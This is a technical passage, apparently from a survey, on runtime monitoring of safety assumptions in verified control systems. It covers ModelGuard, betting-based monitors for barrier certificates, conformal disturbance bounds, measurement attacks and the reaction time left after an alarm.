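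Carpenter and colleagues applied ModelGuard to LiDAR data from the F1/10 car that crashed in the hallway with reflective walls. It found 55 of 88 recordings consistent with the model. In four further test runs, two of which ended in a crash, they considered a hypothetical alarm that goes off when more than two-thirds of the last second's data appear inconsistent. It would have given three seconds' warning of a crash, but four runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The consistency check also ignored the four worst of the 21 rays in each scan because lost rays were common. A scan with four lost rays could therefore pass, and in simulation, deleting five was enough to cause crashes.

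Speed is another limitation. ModelGuard identified consistent data in less than half a second, but confirming with high confidence that data were inconsistent took too long to do while driving. Carpenter and colleagues suggest treating data as suspicious if the tool doesn't quickly find an explanation for them. In a test with a simulated underwater vehicle, 18 of the 36 recordings came from a vehicle with a damaged fin. ModelGuard classified 21 recordings as consistent, so it must have accepted at least three from the damaged vehicle.

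### Does a broken assumption mean an accident?

A system can violate a proof's premise and still be safe, because the proof allows for the worst case. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens. They gave each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and multiplied the estimates. They tested two simulated systems, a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and has a fin that sometimes jams.

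When an assumption failed, the car still reached the top in time in 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed within its limits in 6%. Those rates depend on the faults the team chose to simulate. The combined estimate was only a moderately good predictor of accidents. When one moment that led to a safe outcome was compared with one that did not, the estimate was higher for the safe one about 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle. It overstated the chance of safety by at most about 18 percentage points in both cases.

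Ruchkin and colleagues also point out that a proof whose assumptions are too narrow makes monitoring useless. If a proof assumes zero measurement noise, for example, a monitor will reject the model almost constantly on a real system. Operators would then have to ignore the alarms or turn the monitor off.

### Limiting false alarms

When disturbances are random, a single large residual may be bad luck, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do this for supermartingale certificates, scaled so that B is at least 1 in every unsafe state. They use a betting test like the one for failure rates in the preceding section. The gambler now bets that B will rise, and each step multiplies the initial one unit of wealth by

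1 + λ·(B(next state) − B(current state)),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the next state is known. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which happens in a run with probability at most α if the certificate is valid.

The wealth must never become negative, which limits the size of the bets. If B can fall by up to 0.1 in one step, λ can be at most 10. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.01 per step. With λ = 10, the wealth then grows by 10% per step. The alarm comes after 32 steps with α = 5%, when B has reached 0.42, and after 49 steps with α = 1%, when B has reached 0.59.

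The 5% limit applies to each run, so a robot that makes 100 runs a day could still have about five false alarms a day. Missed violations have no such limit. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction that the system will become unsafe. They also tested the monitor on a learned robot controller that acts on camera images and spoken or written instructions. The monitor, combined with a predefined intervention, reduced the number of unsafe runs and added 0.43 ms of computing time per step.

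### Revising the bound during operation

A system can update its disturbance bound instead of raising an alarm. Adaptive conformal inference widens the bound after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. For a target of 5% misses, each widening is 19 times as large as each narrowing, so the two balance when one prediction in 20 misses. Cao and colleagues object that such methods guarantee coverage only on average or in the long run. A system could meet the 5% target with 95 good predictions followed by five misses in a row, which could cause a crash.

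*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) recomputes a bound on the disturbance from a sliding window of recent data and tests the method on a real robot arm. If the engineer knows how fast the disturbance can change, the guarantee holds with certainty. Otherwise it holds with a chosen probability if the data in the window are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A sudden change in the disturbance violates this condition. With a window of 100 values and a 95% target, the bound is the fifth-highest value, so it takes five steps to reflect a jump.

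*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) estimates which disturbances occurred, uses them to narrow both the set of possible plant models and the disturbance set, and periodically recomputes the reachable sets. This can make a safety proof less conservative. But data from a calm day don't show how strong the next day's gusts will be, and if the disturbance set has to be enlarged, safety must be proved again. For the F1/10 controllers, proving safety took hours for each small slice of starting positions, so a system with such a controller would need proofs for several disturbance bounds prepared beforehand.

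Data collected during deployment, like data collected before it, can refute an assumed Lipschitz constant but not confirm it. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) checks every pair of observed residuals against the constant. With a constant of 3 and measurement errors of up to 0.01, residuals measured at two points 0.04 apart may differ by at most 0.14. If any pair differs by more than its limit, the method does not certify any plan.

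### False measurements

A monitor depends on the same sensors as the controller. Suppose the sensor in the running example gets stuck at zero when the vehicle is at the centre of its lane. The controller then commands nothing, and each new reading is zero as predicted, so every residual is zero. Meanwhile, a steady disturbance of 0.1, which the proof allows, pushes the vehicle out of its lane in 20 steps.

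*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which an attacker makes two different trajectories produce identical measurements. The paper cites a bound by Kaczmarek on the risk of failure, which uses a monitor's missed-alarm rate, false-alarm rate and detection delay. Such a bound is useful when errors are random, but no error rate describes an attacker who can choose the measurements. Detecting the stuck sensor would require a second sensor that doesn't fail in the same way.

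### Time left after the alarm

A program can often stop and undo a mistake, but a car cannot undo its motion, and at 20 m/s it travels 10 m during each half-second of delay. Mitsch and Platzer therefore argue against monitoring only the safety property itself, such as a minimum distance between cars, because a collision may already be unavoidable when the distance gets too small. A monitor should instead check the stopping distance, which depends on speed.

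When a proof has little margin, the system can become unsafe before a check detects that the model no longer holds. With sensor errors of up to 0.1, the vehicle in the running example stays within ±0.3 as long as |w| ≤ 0.1. Suppose the lane edge were at 0.35 and a steady disturbance of 0.2 began. With an unlucky sequence of sensor errors, the vehicle would be at 0.39, past the lane edge, after four steps, while the check that uses the whole history might not raise an alarm until the fifth.

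*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) predicts the region the system is about to enter and verifies the certificate there during operation. If the certificate fails, a fallback can act before the system leaves the certified region. The paper demonstrates this on a satellite approaching another spacecraft. The method finds errors in the certificate early, but its prediction can still be wrong if the plant changes unexpectedly.

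The fallback also has to work on the changed plant. Suppose a in the running example rises from 1 to 1.6, so the vehicle's distance from the centre grows by 10% per step. The model's error is 0.6x, which is too small to detect near the centre. Without other disturbances, the single-step check is certain to raise an alarm only once the vehicle is more than 0.83 from the centre, about nine steps before it reaches the lane edge at 2. Switching to u = −x would bring it back, because each step would then multiply its distance by 0.6. But if a had risen to 2.2, the same fallback would multiply the distance by 1.2, and the vehicle would still leave its lane. The engineer therefore needs a bound on how wrong the model can be after the alarm.
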